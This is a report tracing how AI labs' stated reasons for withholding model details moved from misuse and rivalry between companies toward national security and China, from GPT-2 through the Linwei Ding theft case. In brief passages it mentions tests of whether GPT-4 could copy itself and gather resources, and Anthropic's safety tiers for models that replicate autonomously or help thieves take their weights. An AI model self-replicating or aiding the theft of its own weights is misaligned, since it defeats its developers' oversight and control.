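# How AI labs' stated reasons for secrecy moved from misuse toward rivalry with China, 2023 to 2025

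## What AI labs withhold and the reasons they can give

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They keep much of what they know about their models secret. OpenAI was more open in 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it published most of its research. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 AI developers on 100 disclosure items, and neither OpenAI nor Google earned a point for basic information about its flagship model, such as size and architecture.

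In 2023, AI labs justified their secrecy by citing competitors and the harm people could do with the models. By 2025, they often cited spies, theft and a contest with the Chinese Communist Party. The labs' actual reasons may have changed, or they may have been addressing a different audience or describing old reasons in new words. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what a lab can withhold and who would benefit if the lab disclosed it.

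### What a lab can keep back

- Model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever holds the file can run the model and adapt it, so publication helps almost anyone with suitable hardware: academics and start-ups, but also rival labs, criminals and foreign governments. Five of the 13 companies in the index published the weights of their flagship model, a practice called open weights.
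- Architecture and size, meaning the design of the network and how many numbers it contains. Engineers at other labs gain, because they learn which designs somebody has already paid to test. A spammer gains next to nothing.
- Training data. Other developers learn what to collect, and authors and publishers learn whether a lab used their work. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points at all for describing the properties of their data.
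- The computing power that went into training. Competitors and investors can estimate from it what a model cost, and a foreign government can estimate what it would take to match it. Only IBM and Writer, two firms that sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the figure for their final training run.
- Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power. They mostly help organisations that already have chips, data and engineers, though some tricks for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team.
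- Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Users can look through it for mistakes. A rival can use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- Research papers. A paper can carry most of the items above, and it helps the whole field at once, the lab's rivals included.

The value of stolen weights or methods depends on who takes them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but only that model. A thief who takes methods still has to build a model, but with the necessary chips and people can use them to improve successive generations of models. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of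 its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its inventors described it could have improved every model it trained from then on.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. At that rate, a year's worth of methods would help a rival about as much as tripling its chips. This assumes that one lab held all of the year's progress and the rival had none of it, so the real benefit is surely smaller. Still, it suggests why a country short of chips might want the methods more than the weights. People who have the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

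The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 completely new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and graded a different set of companies. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

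Wan and colleagues also offer reasons why companies withhold this information. Copyright suits make it risky to describe training data (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and companies that invest heavily in computing may see the details as a competitive asset. IBM earned every available point for data, compute and methods, so neither the law nor the market forces a developer to withhold them. But IBM is a weak comparison for a frontier lab, because it put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a competitor who copied that recipe would gain little at the frontier.

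### Not publishing, guarding against theft, refusing customers

People say a lab is "locking down" when it declines to publish, tightens its security or turns away certain customers. These are separate acts, and an argument for one may not support the others.

A lab needs to protect something from theft only if it has decided not to publish it, so the need for protection does not explain that decision. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. That is a good argument for better security, but it does not settle whether a lab should have published the weights in the first place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly take no position on which methods labs should share and which they should secure.

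Companies also treat these acts separately in practice. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as their reason for not disclosing other items. Wan and colleagues think the level of disclosure they ask for weakens security little, if at all, and the conduct of Anthropic and Google suggests that both companies agree.

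Of the ways labs withhold things, refusing customers has the least to do with secrecy, because a lab can refuse to serve a country whose laws or government it objects to and still publish everything about its model. But customers can train another model on the outputs they receive, so a refusal sometimes protects what the lab knows. Only the lab's own explanation can show whether a particular refusal was meant to do that.

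A lab can take a middle course between publishing and silence by giving outsiders access under contract. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it let four universities and institutes study a model it had not yet released.

### Three rationales and a test

Most of what labs have put forward falls under three rationales. The example sentences are invented.

- The misuse rationale: a lab withholds details because people could do harm with them. "We are not releasing the weights, because fraudsters could use the model to write phishing emails."
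- The commercial rationale: a lab withholds details because business rivals would copy them. "We do not discuss our training data, because competitors would assemble the same collection."
- The national-security rationale: a lab withholds details because a rival state, usually China, would gain from them. "We have stopped publishing our training methods, because Chinese developers would use them to catch up."

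A lab can give more than one reason at a time for withholding information, as OpenAI did when it cited both competition and safety in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Speakers' wording is a poor guide to their rationale, so it is better to classify it by the harm they fear. The rationale is misuse if they fear that someone, even someone working for a state, will use the model to harm people, and national security if they fear that a rival state will catch up or pull ahead. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, told VentureBeat that AI models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years, but the danger in question was that malicious actors might use them to develop biological weapons, which is misuse.

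A sincere lab should also behave differently depending on its reason for secrecy. A lab worried about misuse can show nearly everything to researchers it has vetted. A lab worried about business rivals will guard its methods as carefully from American firms as from Chinese ones. A lab worried only about a rival state would have no reason to hide its methods from trustworthy domestic competitors, and it would have to take theft at least as seriously as publication.

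In practice, the commercial and national-security reasons for secrecy are hard to distinguish. A Chinese AI company is both a competitor and a firm under a rival government, so withholding information from it serves both purposes, and a lab can give whichever reason its audience prefers. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the change in labs' stated reasons after 2023.

This report therefore counts a lab's statement as a reason for secrecy only if the lab explains in it why it withholds something. "America must stay ahead of China in AI" does not count, because a lab could believe that and still publish everything. Support for export controls does not count either. These US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to other countries, and for a time they also covered some model weights. A lab that supports them is asking the government to keep chips from China, which does not explain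 why the lab withholds its own papers.

This report covers only the reasons that labs state themselves, so it may miss others that they prefer not to state. For example, copyright suits may well be the real reason why some labs won't describe their training data, but the report excludes that explanation because outsiders inferred it from the labs' incentives.

### The 2018 charter and GPT-2

Early on, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. This is a reason for withholding research, but a vague one. "Security" might mean protection against hackers, abuse or a hostile state, and OpenAI did not specify which.

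In its charter, OpenAI treated rivalry as something to avoid. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building such systems first.

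OpenAI first used the clause on publishing within a year. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release it because of "malicious applications of the technology". The company listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It quoted the charter, called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It did not mention China or give a commercial reason.

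OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset, which was rather little by later standards. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and it disclosed the full model's size (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of training text (40 gigabytes, from 8 million web pages). This selection fits its stated concern about misuse, because a spammer needs the weights, and other people take longer to rebuild them without the code and the data. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could still reproduce the model. It claimed only that its strategy would limit their number at first and give the field more time for discussion.

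The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, wrote that month that OpenAI's release strategy "could have been much better", whether or not the decision to withhold was correct. It objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without giving supporting evidence.

In May, MIT Technology Review later reported, OpenAI revised its stance and adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions, with time in between to study the effects of each. It had released a version with 124 million parameters in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, describes February as the first step of a staged release. The February announcement contained no such plan,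 only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The discrepancy is small, but it shows how soon a lab can start describing a past decision differently.

The partners who studied the larger versions signed an agreement that barred commercial use and required OpenAI's approval before they published anything. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The ban on commercial use might reflect a business interest, but such bans are common in research licences. The publication clause turned the concern about misuse into a binding limit on what OpenAI could keep secret, which a statement in a blog post would not have done.

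By November the case for withholding the full GPT-2 model had weakened. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, it scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to demonstrate that they could. OpenAI had justified its secrecy by citing a danger that people could look for, and it released the full weights after they found little sign of it.

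The search could miss state-sponsored groups, which Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged are very hard to monitor. They placed these groups at the top of three tiers of malicious actors, ranked by skill and resources. They worried that such groups would abuse a text generator, for instance in disinformation campaigns, not that a foreign state would learn how to build one. They wanted less secrecy between labs, and encouraged labs to experiment with ways of telling one another about unpublished work. Before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had not known whether or how quickly anyone else would publish a similar system.

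## The reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-4's details in March 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Four years earlier it had withheld GPT-2's weights but disclosed the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. It disclosed neither for GPT-4. In its technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The list ends with "or similar", which left OpenAI room to withhold more.

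OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item, and the two reasons do not fit every item equally well. Details of the model's size and hardware are useful to a competitor but of little use to a fraudster. Safety is a better reason for withholding the training method, because anyone who rebuilt GPT-4 could leave out its safeguards, though only a large company or a state could afford to rebuild it. The list does not include the weights, which matter most for misuse by people with little money.

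"Safety implications" is also ambiguous. In the system card, a long appendix on the model's risks, OpenAI wrote at length about misuse, but it also described what it called acceleration risk, the danger that labs race each other, safety standards fall, and powerful AI arrives sooner. Publishing methods could add to this risk even if nobody misused the model. This reason for secrecy differs from the misuse, commercial and national-security rationales because the feared harm is faster progress by everyone. OpenAI did not specify whether it had this risk in mind when it withheld GPT-4's details.

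OpenAI gave concern about acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the AI race. They predicted that another six months' delay and quieter publicity would both reduce acceleration, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay. So the concern had a limited influence on OpenAI's conduct.

### What OpenAI did disclose

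The silence was less complete than some of the reaction to it suggested. In the report and the system card, OpenAI disclosed:

- The general design. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers invented. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- The kinds of training data: public material, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. Most of it dates from before the end of September 2021. OpenAI filtered out some erotic text, deliberately included part of a set of school mathematics problems, and let in parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench by accident.
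- Test results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also published its checks for exam questions that the model had already seen in training.
- The accuracy of its forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.
- Methods for making the model refuse harmful requests, including a sample of the written instructions that a second copy of GPT-4 used to grade refusals.
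- Tests by more than 50 outside experts, with examples of the harmful answers an early version gave them.
- Evals, its software for testing models, which it released as open source.
- The names of the staff who worked on each part of the project.

OpenAI showed that it had forecast GPT-4's error accurately without revealing how much computing power it used to train the model. It gave the form of the equation, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's error, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that remains however much computing power one adds. It did not give the values of a, b and c. On the accompanying graph, it set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and measured every smaller model as a fraction of it.

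OpenAI said the most about what GPT-4 could do and how it had made the model safer, and the least about how it had made the model capable, roughly as its 2018 charter had led people to expect. The system card also contains a few omissions that only the misuse rationale explains. For example, when an early version of GPT-4 had described how to make a dangerous chemical at home, OpenAI printed the request but redacted the answer.

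### Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, explained the decision to two reporters that week and ranked the reasons in the same order both times. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reports that OpenAI withheld the details primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm.

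Sutskever was more explicit in an interview with The Verge, saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He explained that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing.

Misuse was the only reason OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. Safety was one of two reasons it gave for withholding GPT-4's details, and its chief scientist said it was the lesser one. His ranking is more credible because safety would have been the more flattering reason to put first. An account in which the labs simply replaced misuse with rivalry with China therefore gets the starting point wrong.

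However, when Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever talked about safety. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said of the earlier openness. He said artificial general intelligence would one day be so powerful that open-sourcing it would make no sense, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

The two answers do not fit together easily. If safety was not yet the main reason to keep GPT-4's details secret, openness about much weaker models can hardly have done much harm. Sutskever may have meant that OpenAI was wrong to adopt openness as a principle because it would have to abandon it once models became dangerous. On that reading, competition explains why OpenAI began withholding details when it did, while safety was its long-term justification. OpenAI would also have been preparing already in 2023 to rely more on the safety argument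 as its models improved.

OpenAI's leaders did not all stand by his prediction. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek unsettled the industry, chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

Sutskever gave the same commercial reason for withholding the training data. Some observers suspected that OpenAI was hiding copyrighted material, at a time when artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing makers of image generators. When asked about this, he replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His silence does little to confirm the suspicion,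 since a company facing possible lawsuits would have reason to avoid the question whatever the answer was.

Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI had reduced GPT-4's tendency to invent facts by teaching it not to. His colleagues Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Lowe gave slightly more detail. Pachocki credited part of the improvement to the model's greater size and larger training set. Lowe described about six months of further training, which drew partly on feedback from ChatGPT users and on conversations that GPT-4 itself had generated. Kahn thought rivals might struggle to match the advantage OpenAI got from having so many users. If he was right, OpenAI could have published its methods and still kept that part of its lead.

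### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that OpenAI had proudly declared in a 98-page paper that it was disclosing nothing about the contents of its training set. This was a slight exaggeration. Schmidt also told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

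William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to withhold such details for business reasons. But he worried about the precedent and about what would happen when the model went wrong. Outside researchers who do not know how a model works cannot easily propose fixes. He and Schmidt both argued that commercial secrecy made safety work harder, so OpenAI's two reasons could conflict.

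GPT-4's exam results, for example, were hard for outsiders to verify. A model may do well on a test because it has seen the questions before, and Kahn noted that machine-learning experts were already asking whether GPT-4's scores were as good as they looked. OpenAI had removed the questions that appeared in the training data, scored each exam again and reported the lower of the two results, but repeating that check required the training data.

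Sutskever conceded that there was merit in the idea that more people studying the models would learn more about them, which would be good. OpenAI had already let certain academic and research institutions use its systems, and in the technical report it committed to independent auditing. It also planned to give more technical details to further third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these third parties or say when it would share the details.

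This is a reasonable way to reconcile secrecy with outside scrutiny, but the outsiders mostly received access to the model's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found early versions ineffective at it. The centre had neither the final version nor the ability to train the model further, and OpenAI acknowledged that the centre would need both before anyone could reliably judge what the released model might do. None of this addressed Schmidt's complaint about the data.

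OpenAI's promise to share more with third parties also does not help establish whether it feared criminals or competitors more, because trusted auditors can keep a secret from both.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a different view from Schmidt and Falcon. She thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but worried about the concentration of power in AI. She believed individual companies should not be making these decisions, and that independent third parties should help judge whether releasing a model made sense. OpenAI's plan only partly matched what she wanted, because third parties would advise but OpenAI would still decide.

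### Anthropic and Google in the same months

Six days before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Anthropic published its own policy on secrecy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The company distinguished research that makes AI systems more capable in general from research on making them safe and checking that they are. It generally did not publish the capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

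This is a much plainer statement of the acceleration argument than OpenAI ever gave for GPT-4. The argument applies equally to anyone who reads the papers, whether at a friendly American university or a Chinese company.

The argument was also convenient, because a company that sells a model has commercial reasons to protect its methods. Two facts suggest that it was more than a pretext. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but used it for safety research and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed, when a release would do less to speed up the field. Anthropic also published some methods, such as Constitutional AI, which makes training depend less on human feedback. It acknowledged that such safety techniques were often economically valuable, so a lab concerned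 only with business rivals would have had reason to keep them secret.

Google's reason was much more plainly commercial, although the company did not announce it. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported, in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had told staff of a new policy at a meeting in February. Google's researchers, who had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, would now share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The obvious example was the Transformer, on which OpenAI had built GPT-4.

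The account relies on two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeats it without adding a source. In the statement the Post printed, a Google spokesperson described how the company reviews AI technology before launch but did not mention papers. Still, other details support the account. An employee who attended the meeting recalled that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game", and a former researcher said papers had to go through repeated, intense reviews by senior staff before release.

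If the report is accurate, it is unusually good evidence of a lab's motive, because Dean was explaining the policy to his own staff and had less reason than Sutskever to choose an explanation that outsiders would like. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly warned in April that AI could cause a lot of harm "on a societal scale", but the reported explanation for holding papers back was about a competitor. The policy also caused discontent among researchers, which makes it less likely that Google adopted it for show. Researchers feared that others would publish their discoveries first, some worried that Google would use the reviews to suppress controversial work, and a number of them left over the restrictions. Google DeepMind, the merged AI unit that Google created that spring, later tightened its publication rules further, again to protect its competitive edge, according to a Financial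 Times report that Márquez cites in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

### Whether China or any other state was among the reasons

OpenAI did not name a country in the sentence announcing that it would withhold GPT-4's details, nor did Sutskever in his published remarks to Fortune and The Verge, where the rivals he described were companies. Dean's rival was OpenAI, another Californian company. Anthropic came closest to mentioning a country when it warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it was warning about racing in general and did not offer this as a reason to keep secrets from any particular country.

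OpenAI treated questions about foreign governments as part of the risk of releasing GPT-4. For the system card, it studied how the model might affect international stability, and concluded that the most likely effect abroad was to increase demand for competing products. It listed government innovation policies and existing export control agreements among the factors that could speed up AI development. The credits name a member of staff for national-security testing. In its discussion of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI found that the model's information would be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without scientific training, which is a concern about misuse.

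The strongest evidence is the sentence in which OpenAI explained why it withheld the details, because the company chose every word. The interviews are weaker evidence that Sutskever gave no thought to rival states, because reporters decide which answers to print and neither article includes a question about a foreign government.

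## How theft of model weights became a stated concern, July 2023 to May 2024

In the spring of 2023, the labs explained why they withheld certain details of their models. In July they also began to describe who they had to keep out. Theft fits any of the three rationales for secrecy, depending on who steals a model and why. Much the same security measures help against all thieves, so a lab can promise better security without saying which ones it is worried about.

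### The White House commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The third was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, set up a programme to detect disloyal or careless insiders, and keep the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

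The text names insiders and hackers as the possible thieves and does not mention foreign states. It describes weights in business terms, with the companies agreeing to treat them as "core intellectual property" and to protect them like their most valuable trade secrets. National security appears mainly in the first commitment, on testing models before release, and the concern there is misuse. The companies promised to check whether a model could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

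The promise also covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. And because it applied to unreleased weights, a company could publish its weights at any time without breaking it. Meta did something close to this. The weights of its first Llama model had leaked in March 2023, and in July, the month of the commitments, it made the weights of Llama 2 widely available, as VentureBeat noted. Meta evidently saw no conflict between protecting a model's weights before release and publishing them afterwards.

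The companies cited misuse as their reason for withholding information from the public. They committed to publishing reports on their new models, including safety tests, but could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

US officials were more specific about who might steal the models. GovAI, a British research organisation, points out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might steal leading companies' models to get ahead. Their warning contained the full national-security rationale. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already briefed leading labs on cybersecurity to pre-empt such threats. So the labs had probably heard the warning about China before they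 made their commitments, although the text of the commitments omits it. They may have found it unconvincing, or they and the White House may have preferred not to name China in a public document.

OpenAI published the same commitments in *Moving AI governance forward* and repeated the pledge on weights in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. In the update, it also announced a team to track severe risks from its models. Its examples were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that copy themselves and adapt. These risks all come from what a model does or what people do with it, and OpenAI did not list a foreign competitor's progress among them.

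### Anthropic's argument for guarding models and research

On 25 July, Anthropic went further than the commitments. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) said that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states". It argued that labs should therefore protect this strategic technology from "theft or misuse" far better than companies normally protect commercial products. Anthropic wanted this protection for the research behind the models as well as for the weights.

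This 2023 sentence comes close to the national-security rationale of 2025, but Anthropic did not explain how a theft would upend relations between states. The sentence covers both a rival government using a stolen model to catch up and a criminal group using one to attack a power grid. Anthropic described the attackers as "highly resourced malicious cyber actors", a category that includes intelligence agencies, but it did not name an agency or a country.

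Anthropic was more concrete about insiders. Its main proposal was two-party control, in which no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a colleague, give a business reason and accept a time limit, so one bribed or disgruntled engineer cannot secretly copy a model. Anthropic wanted labs to apply this to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and said it was already introducing such controls.

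Anthropic also asked the government to treat advanced AI somewhat like critical infrastructure, such as the financial system, with more information sharing between labs and agencies. It suggested that the government first make good security a condition of its contracts with AI companies and cloud providers, and perhaps require it by regulation later. Anthropic wrote the post partly for officials, who were already worried about China, so the post's national-security language may be sincere without reflecting a change in what Anthropic feared.

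### The attackers in the first Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic described in much more detail who it thought might steal model weights, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy ties the precautions for a model to how dangerous the model is. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities.

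| Level | Models it covers | Thieves Anthropic wanted to stop |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Claude 2 and similar models, which show only early signs of dangerous abilities | Opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate on their own | Hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies; states could still succeed, but only at significant expense |
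| ASL-4 (an early guess) | Models that are the main source of national-security risk in some field, can survive and replicate in the real world, or would greatly help a malicious AI programme | States, even with help from many employees and from the model itself |

The policy also explains why anyone worried about misuse should worry about theft. A lab that serves a model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor what customers do. Someone who steals the weights escapes the monitoring and can remove the refusals by further training. Anthropic thought this retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. It therefore judged a model's level by its underlying abilities, as if it had no safeguards.

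Anthropic did not think this argument applied yet. It wrote that merely possessing the models available at the time posed no significant risk of catastrophe, so its concern about misuse of stolen weights was about future models. It said it would still protect the weights of Claude 2 as core intellectual property, in keeping with its White House commitments.

The ranking does not consider nationality. Anthropic put terrorists and industrial spies in the same category because it thought they had roughly similar means, although terrorists would use a model to kill people and spies would use it to make money. It planned to deal with states, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, at higher levels. It wanted to prevent an increase in their "destructive capabilities". By this report's test, that is still a misuse rationale, even though the thief is a government.

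Only the guess about ASL-4 comes closer to a fear of a rival catching up, because one criterion is that the weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". But Anthropic's concern was that such a programme would go on to build catastrophically dangerous systems, and it did not mention America's lead. In the one passage about racing a hostile government, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its own restrictions, after consulting the authorities, if, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

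Two measures in the policy cover information other than weights. At ASL-3, Anthropic would restrict its training techniques and settings to employees who needed to know them, "to avoid proliferation of dangerous AI models and the empowerment of bad actors". This reason is much more about misuse than the one Anthropic gave in March for not publishing capabilities research, which was to avoid speeding up the field.

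The other measure applied to models already on sale. Anthropic said labs should watch for customers who try to extract details of a model through large numbers of prompts, and gave "distillation attacks" as an example. Anthropic already regarded distillation as a security problem in 2023, but did not suggest that the culprits would be Chinese.

Anthropic's later ASL-3 safeguards kept the same limit: in its report on them, Anthropic described security measures that protect weights against non-state actors.

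### RAND's security levels

Anthropic based these measures on a report that Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs and others were still writing. At ASL-3, for example, staff would work with the weights through controlled interfaces and could not download them. Sensitive changes would need approval from several people, guards would sweep the premises for intruders, and decoy systems would lure attackers into revealing themselves.

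RAND published the finished work in 2024 as *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five security levels match a lab's defences to increasingly capable attackers, and the researchers judged that a lab would need the government's help to reach the highest. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 helps explain why. Anthropic thought that making theft prohibitively expensive for a state might require the physical standards that intelligence agencies use for secure rooms, and software protection fit for top-secret material. These measures go beyond what even the strongest technology companies had, and Anthropic expected to need new security research and years of planning.

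A lab can defend itself against criminals with its own money and staff, but once it says that it must also keep out foreign intelligence services, it needs a closer relationship with its own government. A lab that fears theft by states therefore has a reason to talk about national security, even if its underlying worry is still misuse. Labs that want government support also have a reason to emphasise the threat from states.

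### The duty to report on weight security

On 30 October 2023 President Biden made part of this a legal matter in Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later. He used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department demand regular reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. The companies had to report:

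- who owned and possessed the weights of such a model, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them
- how they protected the training process "against sophisticated threats"
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

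This passage of the order required companies to report their security measures but set no minimum standard, so a company with weak security could have complied by describing it. The reporting requirement also did not specify what companies should withhold from the public.

Biden did not say in the order whose threats counted as "sophisticated". He did mention foreigners in a neighbouring clause on cloud computing, which would require US providers to tell the government when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In the rules on testing, he singled out biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. On published weights, he acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks, and his example of a risk was that people could remove a model's safeguards. The order deals with national security at length, but its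 examples are mostly about what people might do with a model.

Some advocates of openness thought officials were already going too far. VentureBeat reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, recommended a Stanford paper on open models to policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium". His complaint concerns the publication of weights more than their protection from thieves. But the two issues are hard to separate in practice, because someone who thinks of weights as weapons will want to keep them from both criminals and the general public.

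The reporting duty did not last. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. Its nearest counterpart, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk would govern this access, which suggests that officials now also had to reassure companies that the government itself would not leak.

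### The case of Linwei Ding

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, with stealing the company's AI secrets. Until then, the labs' statements about insiders had described hypothetical cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, soon cited the case in an essay about China and lax security at AI labs.

Ding took documents about the hardware and software used to train and run large models, not model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A competitor could not have run a Google model with them, but could have used them to build computers to train its own. In this respect they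 are closer to algorithmic secrets than to model weights.

He uploaded the files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The Department of Justice put the total at more than 2,000 pages, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on earlier Reuters coverage, put it at about 14,000.

Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document he circulated that November, which refers to Google's computing platform and says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and had an intern use his identity card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. In December 2023,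 less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The theft charges correspond fairly well to the commercial rationale for secrecy, and the espionage charges to the national-security one. Prosecutors had to address the loss to Google for the theft charges, and for economic espionage they also had to prove that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

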